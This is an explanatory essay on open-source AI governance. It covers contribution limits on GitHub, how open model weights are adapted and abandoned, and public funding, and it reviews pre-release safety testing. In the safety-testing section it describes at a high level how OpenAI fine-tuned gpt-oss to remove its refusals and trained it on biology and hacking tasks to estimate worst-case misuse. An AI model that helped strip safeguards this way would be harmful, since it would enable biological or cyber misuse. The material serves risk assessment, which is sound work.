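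From 13 February 2026, GitHub let maintainers turn off pull requests or reserve them for collaborators, who have write access to the repository. GitHub recommended the first option for projects that want to share their work "without managing contributions". Companies had wanted a way to turn off pull requests for some time. Google's *Disable repository/org features on GitHub*, written before this setting existed, explains how to make a bot close every incoming pull request.

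In June, GitHub let maintainers cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Since October, they have also been able to automatically exempt older accounts or people with enough accepted changes. On 29 June, GitHub extended the collaborators-only option to issues, the public threads where users report bugs and request features.

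The limit on issues could do more harm than the others. People who can't write code can still describe a crash, and OpenAI and the other companies that refuse code contributions say they want such reports. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, considers issues the main way for people who don't program to report problems. A project that closes both issues and pull requests still publishes its code but loses its main public channels for hearing from users.

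Relatively few widely used projects have banned AI-written contributions. The website Open Source Says No tracks the policies of such projects, most of which have at least 5,000 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). Chiang reports that 24 of the 221 projects listed by 20 November 2026 banned AI-generated contributions. Most of the others accepted them on conditions, such as disclosure or human review.

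The 24 bans are 11% of the projects in the tracker, not of all open-source projects, because the tracker includes only projects that have a policy. An earlier study of the 1,000 most-starred active repositories on GitHub found AI policies in only 118. In *You can contribute if you*, Robles and German (2026) combined those 118 with another list and examined 209 projects. They found that maintainers mainly wanted to protect their own time, keep a human responsible for each change, and leave room for newcomers to learn.

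A ban on AI-written code also differs from a ban on outside contributors. The developers of Servo, a web browser engine, refuse AI-generated code but welcome people who write their own. OpenAI refuses all outside code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The search engine Meilisearch bans AI-generated material in "external contributions", so the policy does not apply to its own staff.

### Have these projects become public source?

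Robles and German describe five projects that restrict outside code while their maintainers use AI agents heavily. Two are Codex and the Ladybird browser. In a third, Swamp, the internal team writes all the code. The fourth, Symfony Language Tools, has turned off pull requests but takes issues, which its maintainers pass to coding agents once they understand the problem. The fifth, Ghostty, accepts code from anyone a maintainer has vouched for.

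They give much the same reason as OpenAI, that reviewing a stranger's fix can take longer than writing one, and coding agents have widened the gap. Robles and German call the result a "stewardship community", in which a small group writes the software and a larger one reports problems and explains what it needs. They compare it to a land trust, which looks after land for a community without letting everyone manage it.

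The comparison to a land trust suits Ladybird better than Codex, because a land trust has a duty to the people it holds land for, and a non-profit runs Ladybird. OpenAI owes Codex's users nothing beyond the licence and may develop Codex entirely for its own paying customers. Codex is therefore public source. Ladybird is not, because no company controls it, and neither is Ghostty, because outsiders can still become contributors.

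Community projects have the same shortage of reviewers. The volunteers behind Godot, a free program for making video games, tightened their contribution rules in June 2026. They wrote in the Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) that they had long been short of reviewers and could no longer ignore the problem. They had put up with the tedium of reviewing partly because it taught newcomers who might later become maintainers, but it teaches nobody when a contributor merely pastes the feedback into a chatbot. A project can therefore limit pull requests without a company taking it over, so counts of restrictive policies are poor evidence that public source is spreading.

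Robles and German worry most about who will replace today's maintainers. Newcomers used to gain trust by sending in one fix after another, but now an insider often has to choose them first, and people tend to choose others like themselves. Users with unusual needs can also no longer improve their chances of getting a feature by writing it themselves, and can only ask for it. Robles and German don't recommend reopening pull requests to everyone, because the burden of reviewing them would return.

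Robles and German's concern about succession applies more to volunteer projects than to company ones. OpenAI can hire another engineer when one leaves, but a project with one maintainer and a team of agents may look very active until the maintainer quits. Robles and German offer no data yet on whether restricted projects do worse, and the effects could take years to appear.

Anyone shut out of a project may still fork it, and AI makes this easier. Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, cites Simon Willison's argument that ordinary users can now have an agent fix their own copy of a program. But Bleasel points out that a fork contains the code only as it was on the day of copying. The web company Cloudflare rebuilt a rival's framework, Next.js, and still uses agents to track changes to the original every day. Anthropic bought Bun, an openly licensed tool for running JavaScript, although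 it could have copied the code for free. Bleasel's explanation that Anthropic was paying for the people is convincing, because a fork would have given it control of the code but not the programmers who understand it best.

### Shared control and concentrated power

Companies that build on someone else's project have good reason to prefer shared control. The programmer whose company left Hugging Face's projects told Osborne and colleagues that such a licence change "would never have happened at a foundation project". "Never" is too strong, but a company with one vote among many would find it much harder to change a licence suddenly. Another interviewee said that control by a single company drives others away on principle, even if that company manages the project well. Yue and Nagle's results support this for chip makers, but not for firms that only use PyTorch.

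Decisions are usually faster when one organization controls a project. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, found that decisions by committee take time and effort to coordinate. OpenAI can change Codex's design without persuading anyone outside the company. For a product with several similar competitors, that speed may matter more than outside patches, particularly now that agents write so much of the code. It matters less for a shared standard such as MCP, which is useful only if competitors adopt it.

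A foundation doesn't guarantee that control is really shared. In the 14-project study, companies that sponsored community projects usually had a large influence and sometimes the final say. Osborne and colleagues cite research showing that IBM continued to dominate the Eclipse Foundation's projects long after setting up the foundation. In OpenStack, a foundation-run project for cloud computing, a tenth of the companies made about 80% of the commits. Doing most of the work doesn't give a company most of the votes, but the two are hard to separate in practice, because a company that employs the main programmers can move them to other work if the board outvotes it.

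Companies also have their own reasons for giving projects away. Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, studied 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation. Companies hoped that sharing control would attract outside contributors, cut development costs and help them influence industry standards. Developers inside the companies often pushed for the donations. These motives don't make a donation insincere, but companies are likely to give up control once it is worth little to them. Yue and Nagle suggest that Meta did this with PyTorch.

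Some critics object more broadly that openness does little to spread power in the AI industry, whoever runs the projects. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known version of this argument in *Nature* in 2024. Osborne summarises the earlier work behind it as arguing that large companies present open source as an alternative to their own dominance while using it to set standards and collect other people's improvements. Free software also doesn't supply the chips, data, skilled staff and vast computing power needed to build a leading model.

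The companies have said much of this themselves. A leaked 2023 Google memo recommended that the company "own the ecosystem and let open source work for us". Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's shareholders that PyTorch's popularity had "been very valuable for us" because Meta could easily use research that others had done with it.

The argument is right about the industry as a whole. Meta's decision to share control of PyTorch didn't enable anyone to train a frontier model, and the companies that gained board seats included Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But the argument can understate how useful openness is to the software's users. A small firm that builds on PyTorch pays nothing for it and can keep its version whatever the board decides. The licence gave the firm that independence even when Meta was in charge. Meta's transfer mostly redistributed power among large companies, so it protects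 a chip maker with a board seat but makes little difference to anyone without one.

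## How published weights are changed, fixed and abandoned

A stranger's bug fix to PyTorch may change only three lines of code, so a maintainer can read them and test the part of the program they affect before accepting the fix. Nobody can review a change to a model's weights this way, because the weights come from training.

A training program gives the model an example and measures the error in its output. It calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, then adjusts all the weights by tiny amounts accordingly. It repeats this for an enormous number of examples. The same weights contribute to answers about drug doses, French verbs and tax law, so further training that corrects one kind of answer can make another worse.

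In *Açık Ağırlıklar*, a Turkish essay on open weights, Gözükeleş (2026) explains that reading and editing a model's parameters is an impractical way to inspect or adapt it. People have to try different prompts, analyse the training data or train the model further instead. Researchers can make a few targeted edits directly, but they still have to test the model afterwards to see what else changed.

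Hugging Face has the tools for outside contributions. It stores each model in a Git repository, the kind of version-controlled folder that programmers use for code, and several people can commit changes to it (Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, 2023, *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*). An outsider could use a pull request to propose a new weights file. The publisher would see that billions of numbers had changed but not how the changes affected the model, and would have to repeat every test before accepting the file. Even then, the new weights might contain something harmful that the tests missed.

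Outsiders can propose readable changes earlier, to the code and data that go into the next model. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* describes Marin, an open laboratory that develops its models in public through pull requests and community code review. But these changes don't affect any model until somebody pays for another training run.

### Copies that seldom return to the original

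Most outsiders change their own copy of a model. They may fine-tune all of its weights, or leave the original weights alone and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that users load alongside them. Others compress the model by storing each weight less precisely, which developers call quantisation. A model with 30 billion weights takes up about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 15 at four bits. The compressed model may fit on a good home computer, though it usually loses some accuracy. People also merge related models, such as by averaging their weights, and then test whether the result combines their strengths.

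*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced these changes through the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and the rest by compression. Only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own. Llama 3 had more than 10,000 variants, according to *AI Exchange Platforms* (2025).

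Developers rarely merge these variants back into the original model. A version fine-tuned on legal contracts may be worse at everything else, and a compressed copy contains less information than the original, so it has nothing to add. Developers also can't apply two separate fine-tunes one after the other, as they could two code patches, and be confident that both will still work.

Users send the original developers bug reports and suggestions through GitHub, Hugging Face and chat groups. Some outside organisations work more closely with developers, such as AI Singapore, which has worked with both Meta's Llama team and Google's Gemma team. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* found that such partnerships can include early access to models and contributions of data. But the developers choose their partners, much as Meta chose which hardware companies to meet about PyTorch.

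Many users get their models from an intermediary. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examines downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. The largest share, 16.4%, went to lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models for home computers. DeepSeek came second with 9.6%.

### How much collaboration there is

Most model repositories have no community. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) examined 348,181 models on Hugging Face in October 2023 and found that 1% of them accounted for 99% of downloads. It also found that 87% of the repositories had only one contributor, and that 89% of developers had never worked on a model with anyone else on the platform.

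Google, Meta and OpenAI had between 40% and 60% of model downloads before late 2022, but Longpre and colleagues found that their share then fell sharply as downloads shifted to independent developers, online groups and Chinese companies. More people now publish popular models, but this doesn't mean that more people work on each one.

*The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) covers comments and pull requests for 1.12 million models published between May 2022 and December 2024. Only 8.5% of the models had any. Activity on a model lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people. It usually peaked at release and fell steeply over the next 50 days, and the largest communities shrank fastest. Activity on the site as a whole grew enormously over the same period, so users had moved on to newer models.

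The 43-day figure measures discussion on one website, not how long a model stays in use. A hospital could run a model for years without posting a comment. Downloads are not a reliable measure of use either. Longpre and colleagues found that automatic programs keep downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. For example, vLLM, a tool for running models, downloads a small Meta model whenever its developers run their tests. How long people keep using open models is therefore uncertain.

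The pull requests that Choksi and colleagues found were mostly about documentation. An exception was Geneformer, a model of gene activity whose maintainer received substantial technical contributions from other researchers. There seems to be no published figure for how often publishers accept outside changes to weights, and an acceptance rate for all pull requests to model repositories would mostly reflect corrections to documentation.

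Figures for code are easier to find. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that maintainers had merged 82.8% of 6,135 closed pull requests written by people. The sample was not limited to outsiders and excluded requests still waiting for an answer, which can take a long time. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) followed proposals to add new training methods to seven open-source training programs, and 17 of the 28 unmerged pull requests were still open after a median of 196 days.

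People do collaborate on the software around models. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied 134 posts and their comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. One member had fine-tuned a model called WizardVicunaLM but could not afford to train larger versions, so others donated computing power and trained them. Members also pooled their tests of compressed models to measure how much each level of compression reduced accuracy.

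The enthusiasts' most durable work was on tools that run many different models. When updates to one of these tools, llama.cpp, kept breaking people's set-ups, a forum member started a fork called KoboldCpp to provide a more stable version. Users also backed a common file format. Lee and colleagues studied a single forum, so these examples can't show how common such cooperation is. They do help explain why model repositories look deserted, since people have a reason to work instead on shared tools, which remain useful when the next model comes out.

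### What became of BLOOM

BLOOM is the best-known attempt to build a large model collectively. More than 1,000 people from 66 countries and 250 organisations contributed through the BigScience project. Hugging Face coordinated the work, and the French government subsidised time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. Contributors could influence BLOOM's data, design and tests before training finished and the weights were fixed.

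After BLOOM's release in 2022, the people who had built it had much less to do. Osborne, Ding and Kirk found that 18 people had committed changes to its repository, more than for any other model on Hugging Face but under 2% of the number who had helped build it. Choksi and colleagues also ranked BLOOM among the models with the steadiest participation. Even so, 18 committers would be few for a major software project.

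BigScience does not seem to have trained a successor to BLOOM. People can still download and study the weights, but few companies would build a new product on a model from 2022.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, offers a way to see what was missing. The paper draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied communities that had managed shared forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to share eight features:

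- clear boundaries around the resource and its members
- rules that suit local conditions and match what people take to what they contribute
- a say for those affected in changing the rules
- monitoring by people who answer to the members
- penalties that increase with the seriousness of the offence
- cheap and quick ways to settle disputes
- official recognition of the members' right to organise
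- for larger systems, several layers of organisation

Garrido-Merchán applies these to five things that people might hold in common: data, computing power, models, knowledge (including tests), and energy. BigScience is an example for models. Copying a model's weights doesn't deplete them the way fishing depletes a fishery, but Garrido-Merchán argues that hosting, documenting and defending a shared resource takes labour and money, which do run out.

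BigScience did well on the third feature while building BLOOM, because the people affected helped make the rules. After the release it did poorly on the second, since anyone could take the model without having to contribute to its upkeep. Collective control of a model is also worth much less without lasting access to computing power. BigScience shared the model but only borrowed the supercomputer, so its members could not simply decide to train another one.

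### One fault in three settings

Suppose a program that reads prescriptions sometimes mistakes micrograms for milligrams, making the dose a thousand times too high. The fault might be in a code library, a hosted model or downloaded weights.

If the fault is in an open-source library, a programmer at a pharmacy can find the line of code that misreads the abbreviation and correct the pharmacy's copy the same day. The programmer then submits the fix as a pull request, or reports the bug if the project doesn't accept outside code. A maintainer corrects the official version, adds a test to catch the error if it returns, and publishes an update. Automated tools can alert developers who still use the old version. The Allen Institute for AI similarly found a bug in how PyTorch shuffled numbers and reported it to PyTorch's developers.

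If a pharmacy uses a hosted model that gives a wrong dose, its staff can see the error but can't examine the model. They can report the error, but only the provider can retrain the model. Once the provider does, every customer gets the correction without installing anything.

Customers get all the provider's other changes the same way, whether they want them or not. One member of r/LocalLLaMA complained that unannounced updates to a hosted model had broken their work. In *Open 'AI' models are the future*, a linguist at the University of California San Diego objects that researchers cannot confirm that a hosted model is the one they used yesterday.

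The pharmacy can download the weights and privately test thousands of prescriptions to learn when the error occurs. It can then fine-tune the model on correct examples and check that its other answers have not become worse. This fixes only the pharmacy's copy. If the pharmacy publishes the fine-tuned model, it adds one more variant to the family, and other users have to find it and decide whether to trust it.

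The original developer may correct the fault in its next model. A hospital that fine-tuned the old model would then normally have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing on the new weights. Anyone using a compressed copy would have to compress the new model or wait for an intermediary to do it.

| | Who can find the cause? | Who can fix it? | How does the fix reach users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Code library** | Anyone able to read the code | Anyone in their own copy, and maintainers in the official version | Developers install an update |
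| **Hosted model** | The provider | The provider | Everyone gets it at once, perhaps without notice |
| **Downloaded weights** | Anyone can test for it, but the cause may lie in unpublished data | Anyone in their own copy, with further training | Each downstream developer replaces or retrains its copy |

The best immediate remedy for a dangerous error like this one may be for the pharmacy to add a few lines of ordinary code outside the model that reject any dose above a safe limit. A reviewer can read that code, and it works with both hosted and downloaded models. It helps less with faults that nobody can describe in a simple rule, such as a tendency to leave important symptoms out of a summary.

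### Weights cannot be recalled

A publisher that discovers a serious fault in a model can delete its own copy, post a warning and release a corrected version, but it can't delete anyone else's copy. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research that describes open models as lacking an "undo button".

Even weights that a company never meant to publish can stay in circulation. Choksi and colleagues list Miqu, a leaked model from Mistral, among the models with the most sustained activity on Hugging Face. When Meta refused some people access to Llama 3, other users directed them to copies uploaded elsewhere.

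Warnings can also fail to reach the people who need them. One Hugging Face repository carries Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) under the name Optime-30B, so someone who downloads the model there might not realise that a later warning about Muse Glimmer applies to it. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of models had no model card, the summary sheet where such a warning would normally appear. Cards also tended to get shorter as people adapted a model, and variants sometimes had more permissive licences than the originals allowed. A developer using a model that has been adapted several times may not know which conditions apply or whose warnings to follow.

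Old versions of software, like old model weights, stay in use for years, but developers can often update a library with little other work. A downstream developer of a model has to notice the new release, work out whether their own variant has the fault it fixes, and pay for retraining and tests. Gözükeleş counts this responsibility for security, monitoring and updates among the disadvantages of running open weights.

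The same permanence protects users, because a publisher cannot withdraw or alter the copies they already have. This mattered to Llama's users when Meta changed its approach.

### Meta after Llama

Meta released Muse Spark, its next major model after Llama 4, in April 2026 without downloadable weights. This worried developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had warned in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that companies like Meta could stop releasing models at any time.

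On 10 August 2026, Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark, meaning that Meta trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one. Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a Mac or a PC with one consumer graphics card, according to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026). Llama.cpp and several other tools supported it from the first day, according to *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (Hugging Face, 2026). Lee and colleagues had asked publishers to prepare this kind of support, because volunteers otherwise spend much of their time getting new models to work.

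Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, which Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old". The new license gives users more rights than they had with Llama, but Meta alone still decides whether to train or publish another version.

Meta also promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It is unclear whether Meta did so. At the end of October, Gözükeleş still described Muse Spark as available only through Meta's own services.

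Llama's users kept the weights they had downloaded, the thousands of variants and the tools built around them, and could go on using them all under Meta's licence. But they had no newer Llama to move to. Muse Glimmer is a different model, so a firm can't expect its changes to Llama to carry over. The hospital supplier that had fine-tuned Llama to summarise patients' records would have to train Muse Glimmer or a competitor's model on its examples and repeat its tests.

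Suppliers that kept their training examples and tests are much better placed than those that kept only the finished weights, because they can compare several new models and repeat the fine-tuning on the best one. This takes money and skilled staff, but far less of both than training a large model from scratch.

Costs help explain Meta's change of mind. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of the publisher's costs at the time. Companies must therefore be publishing mainly for longer-term advantages. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that Meta hoped to benefit from Llama by making models cheap and selling other things, but that this is hard to keep up when competing costs billions of dollars.

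The estimate comes from an economic model, so it depends on assumptions about what publishers want. But if it is roughly right, a company's supply of open models depends on its long-term strategy. Outsiders have no say when that strategy changes, and one good release under an open licence doesn't make the next more certain.

### What a fork of a model needs

When HashiCorp changed Terraform's licence, the developers of OpenTofu needed the old code and enough programmers to maintain it. People who want to continue an abandoned model need different things depending on how much further they want to develop it.

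People who download a model's weights need only suitable hardware and some examples to keep it running and adapt it to particular tasks, and volunteers routinely do this. To update its general knowledge, they must train it on a large amount of new text, mixed with enough material like the original data to keep it from losing older abilities. Without a description of the original training data, they have to guess what to include. To change the model's basic design or remove the influence of some of its data, they usually have to train a new model from scratch.

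Tan and colleagues note that training a modern model takes thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months. The original data has also become harder to get. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025.

Expertise is scarce too. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, a developer at the SpeakLeash Foundation, which trains Polish language models, says its internal team did most of the training because few people in Poland had the necessary knowledge. EleutherAI also gets few outside contributions to its training code.

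In software, the threat of a fork gives unhappy users some influence, because the owner may lose its community. Choksi and colleagues argue that forks will probably never have this effect for models, since users will have left for a newer model before anyone can organise a fork. They are right about forks, but users can also put pressure on a publisher by leaving. Meta competes with DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google for developers, who can switch if they dislike Meta's terms. This pressure lasts only while several companies keep publishing good models, and any of them could stop.

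### Public money for hosting and upkeep

Tan and colleagues want governments to reduce this dependence. They argue that public money should pay for running models, fine-tuning them and collecting user feedback, as well as initial training. Universities, national laboratories, non-profits and other publicly accountable institutions would host and maintain the models. Private companies would be required, or at least encouraged, to commit to openness, safety and community control.

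Some public support for open models already exists. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States runs open-weight models on shared hardware so researchers can study their internal workings. Sweden trained GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT performed poorly in Nordic languages. BLOOM also had public support, but only for a single project.

One objection is that the market already provides access to open models, since companies such as Hugging Face host them and many cost little to use. Tan and colleagues reply that commercial hosts can withdraw their services, so access today does not guarantee access later. Meta's switch to a closed model supports their argument, but Meta returned to open models four months later and many alternatives remained available, which suggests that users were in less danger than the argument implies.

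Another objection is that publicly funded projects are often slow and wasteful, and that the companies they pay may come to control them. Tan and colleagues point to GPS and the physics laboratory CERN as public successes. Both examples are encouraging but selective, and neither project had to replace its main product every few months to stay useful. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that Meta and similar companies would benefit if taxpayers covered the cost of running open models, and they do not estimate their plan's cost.

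Under the proposal, people who used a public host would get corrections as quickly as customers of a private one, and the host could keep old versions available for research. People who had downloaded the weights would still have to update their own copies. Public maintenance would be most valuable for models that companies have little reason to support, such as those for smaller languages or specialised sciences.

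Demand is a harder problem. In May 2025, one version of Llama had about 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 900,000 for EleutherAI's Pythia and 29,000 for a version of OLMo 2. Tan and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that open-source developers need public support to compete. The figures could equally mean that a government might pay to maintain a model few people want.

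Governments would therefore do better to fund lasting capacity than to promise to maintain particular models indefinitely. Shared computers, training data, tests and the staff who understand them would remain useful when a new model replaced an old one. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend a similar approach, a strategy for public-interest computing that covers developing, fine-tuning and running models. They wrote their report for a certification scheme for digital public goods, under which no AI system had yet qualified.

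## Safety review before and after release

A public host cannot correct copies of a faulty model that people have already downloaded, so a publisher's best chance to deal with a dangerous model is before release, when it can still retrain the model, delay it or keep it private. Outsiders usually cannot examine the model until after it is released.

### What a publisher has to test

When a company runs a model on its own servers, much of the protection is outside the model. The company can screen requests, check answers before users see them, watch for abuse and close accounts. Downloaded weights come with none of these safeguards. Their only protection is what the company trained into them, mainly a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can remove it.

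Tests of the released version show how a model behaves when users don't modify it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of earlier open-weight models, including Gemma and Llama 3, estimated possible harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests. A refusal rate is useful to a firm building a chatbot, but it is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with the same weights.

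Most attackers would not need much skill. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the people who might misuse a model into four groups, from ordinary users who run whatever they can find to organisations with resources like the developer's own. If one expert team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users can download it. The original developer can't choose which groups get the model, so it has to plan for the most capable group.

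People can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes erodes its safety training. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the change. A firm that fine-tunes a model to summarise patients' records would have to repeat the safety tests as well as the medical ones.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They trained a near-final copy of the model to stop refusing requests, then trained one version further on biology and another on hacking exercises. OpenAI did not release either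 version.

The team wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, "High" means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The team also wanted to know how much the release would add to what people could already do with other models.

The biology version answered long written questions better than OpenAI's expert baseline, but it was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. The biology version was generally the most capable of the open models, though often by a small margin.

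Training on hacking exercises made little difference. None of the versions could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws, but making them on a live system would probably attract attention.

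OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

This was a far more serious test than counting refusals, and OpenAI used training tools that few attackers have, but it may not have found the worst case. The training sets were fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and the team did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered from the original training data. The team left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because it thought the model was nowhere near the threshold. It also did not fine-tune the competing open models in the same way, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison and so erred on the side of caution.

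A more basic problem with comparing a model to existing ones is that the case for releasing it can become stronger as other models improve, even if the model itself is no safer. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested the biology version of gpt-oss against DeepSeek's R1 and found that gpt-oss was generally better. Two stronger open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while OpenAI was still testing. Adding them to the comparison strengthened the case for release, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

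If every publisher compares its model only with the latest release, a series of small increases in risk could lead to a very dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend that publishers also consider the absolute level of risk.

### What the outside reviewers could do

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its methods. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. Their advice led to improvements in the study, such as added training data about errors in laboratory procedures and a new test written from procedures that were not available online.

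METR made 17 of the recommendations. It deliberately limited its review to suggestions that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days (METR, 2025). The reviewers first received a draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial on another model, o4-mini. METR did not attempt a full assessment of gpt-oss or consider whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR considered five of its six urgent requests met. The remaining request was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them. This is a serious gap, because outsiders can compare gpt-oss's scores with those of other models but can't tell how close it came to those thresholds.

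OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's account before publication. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but METR did remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request. This is OpenAI's usual arrangement. The company says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviews such publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that it offers to pay external reviewers regardless of what they find.

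OpenAI says it asked for a review of its methods rather than a repeat of the experiment because few organisations outside the big AI companies could run one on that scale. That is probably true, and it is a good argument for the public computing capacity that Tan and colleagues want. Until that capacity exists, the company that wants to release a model will often be the only one able to test it properly.

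### A framework for deciding on release

Other companies were free to test less. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding which models were safe to publish, so one company could release a model that another would have considered too dangerous. Meta had recently released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment of the model under its own safety framework.

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM family of open-weight models, proposed a standard. Their framework, by Tse and colleagues, covers only open-weight models whose capabilities in risky fields are near those of the best models available.

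It uses two kinds of threshold from a companion framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab. Red lines are unacceptable outcomes, such as serious help with a biological attack, and yellow lines are early warnings that a model is approaching one. To decide where a particular model stands, a developer considers four things:

- where and how people will run the model
- who might misuse it, or cause harm with it by accident
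- what it could do after a well-resourced group had trained it further
- how well society could withstand the resulting harm

A model crosses a threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The developer can't control who runs an open-weight model or where, so Tse and colleagues would apply the threshold at a lower level of capability than for a closed model. A model that helps people find software flaws might be acceptable on a company's servers, where staff can monitor its use, but too dangerous to publish.

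The reasoning is sound, but the framework gives no formula or units for combining the four judgements, so two careful developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Its treatment of society's resilience is also doubtful. Tse and colleagues write that a model may fall above or below the threshold depending on the society that receives it, but published weights are available to every society at once. A publisher in a country where laboratories screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences would still have to consider countries where they don't.

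The next step in the framework is a marginal-risk comparison, which estimates how much the release adds to the risk from existing tools and models. Releases that exceed the best closed models need the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continued monitoring. Those that match them need standard tests, and those well below them need only light checks. Developers should test again if they change the training data or methods, the tools the model can use, or how they release it.

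OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with both closed and open models, and the choice of baseline matters. An open model that only equals a closed one may still add a lot of risk, because users of the closed model have to get past the company's filters and monitoring. Closed models also keep improving, so a model that counts as well below them in 2028 could qualify for light checks and yet be more dangerous than any model available in 2026. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether small increases have added up, but the red lines still have to set a limit that stays fixed as other models improve.

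After this analysis, the developer puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have altered to cause harm | Publishes the weights, with documentation and some monitoring afterwards |
| **Yellow** | Tolerable only with further protection | Releases in stages, limits access to approved users, or offers the model only on its own servers while it decides |
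| **Red** | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release |

The yellow zone is the most useful part of the framework because it gives developers options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Vetted researchers can study a model privately and get many of the benefits of open weights. But a model that only approved users may download is not open source, so developers who follow the framework sometimes protect the public by withholding the rights that make a release open.

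Tse and colleagues want auditors to have full access to the weights, and they suggest that developers set up internal committees to govern open releases. But they leave the choice of zone to the developer and do not give auditors the power to block a release.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. During that time, the company would test and strengthen the model's safeguards and give selected security partners access. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a Concordia AI researcher knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons.

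Z.AI described three layers of protection for GLM-5.3: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training would still apply once people could download the model and run it themselves. Z.AI acknowledged that it could not then control how they changed or used it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

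The company's own model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports results that are good reason for concern. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly above the leading closed models in the comparison. On ExploitBench, which tests the usually harder task of writing working attacks, it scored 54.4, up from 24.4 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Only two closed models did better, and no other model in the comparison scored above 40.

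OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by arguing that other open models could already do about as much. Z.AI could not easily make that argument for GLM-5.3, at least for writing attacks. According to Z.AI's own evidence, the release gave the public a large increase in this dangerous ability.

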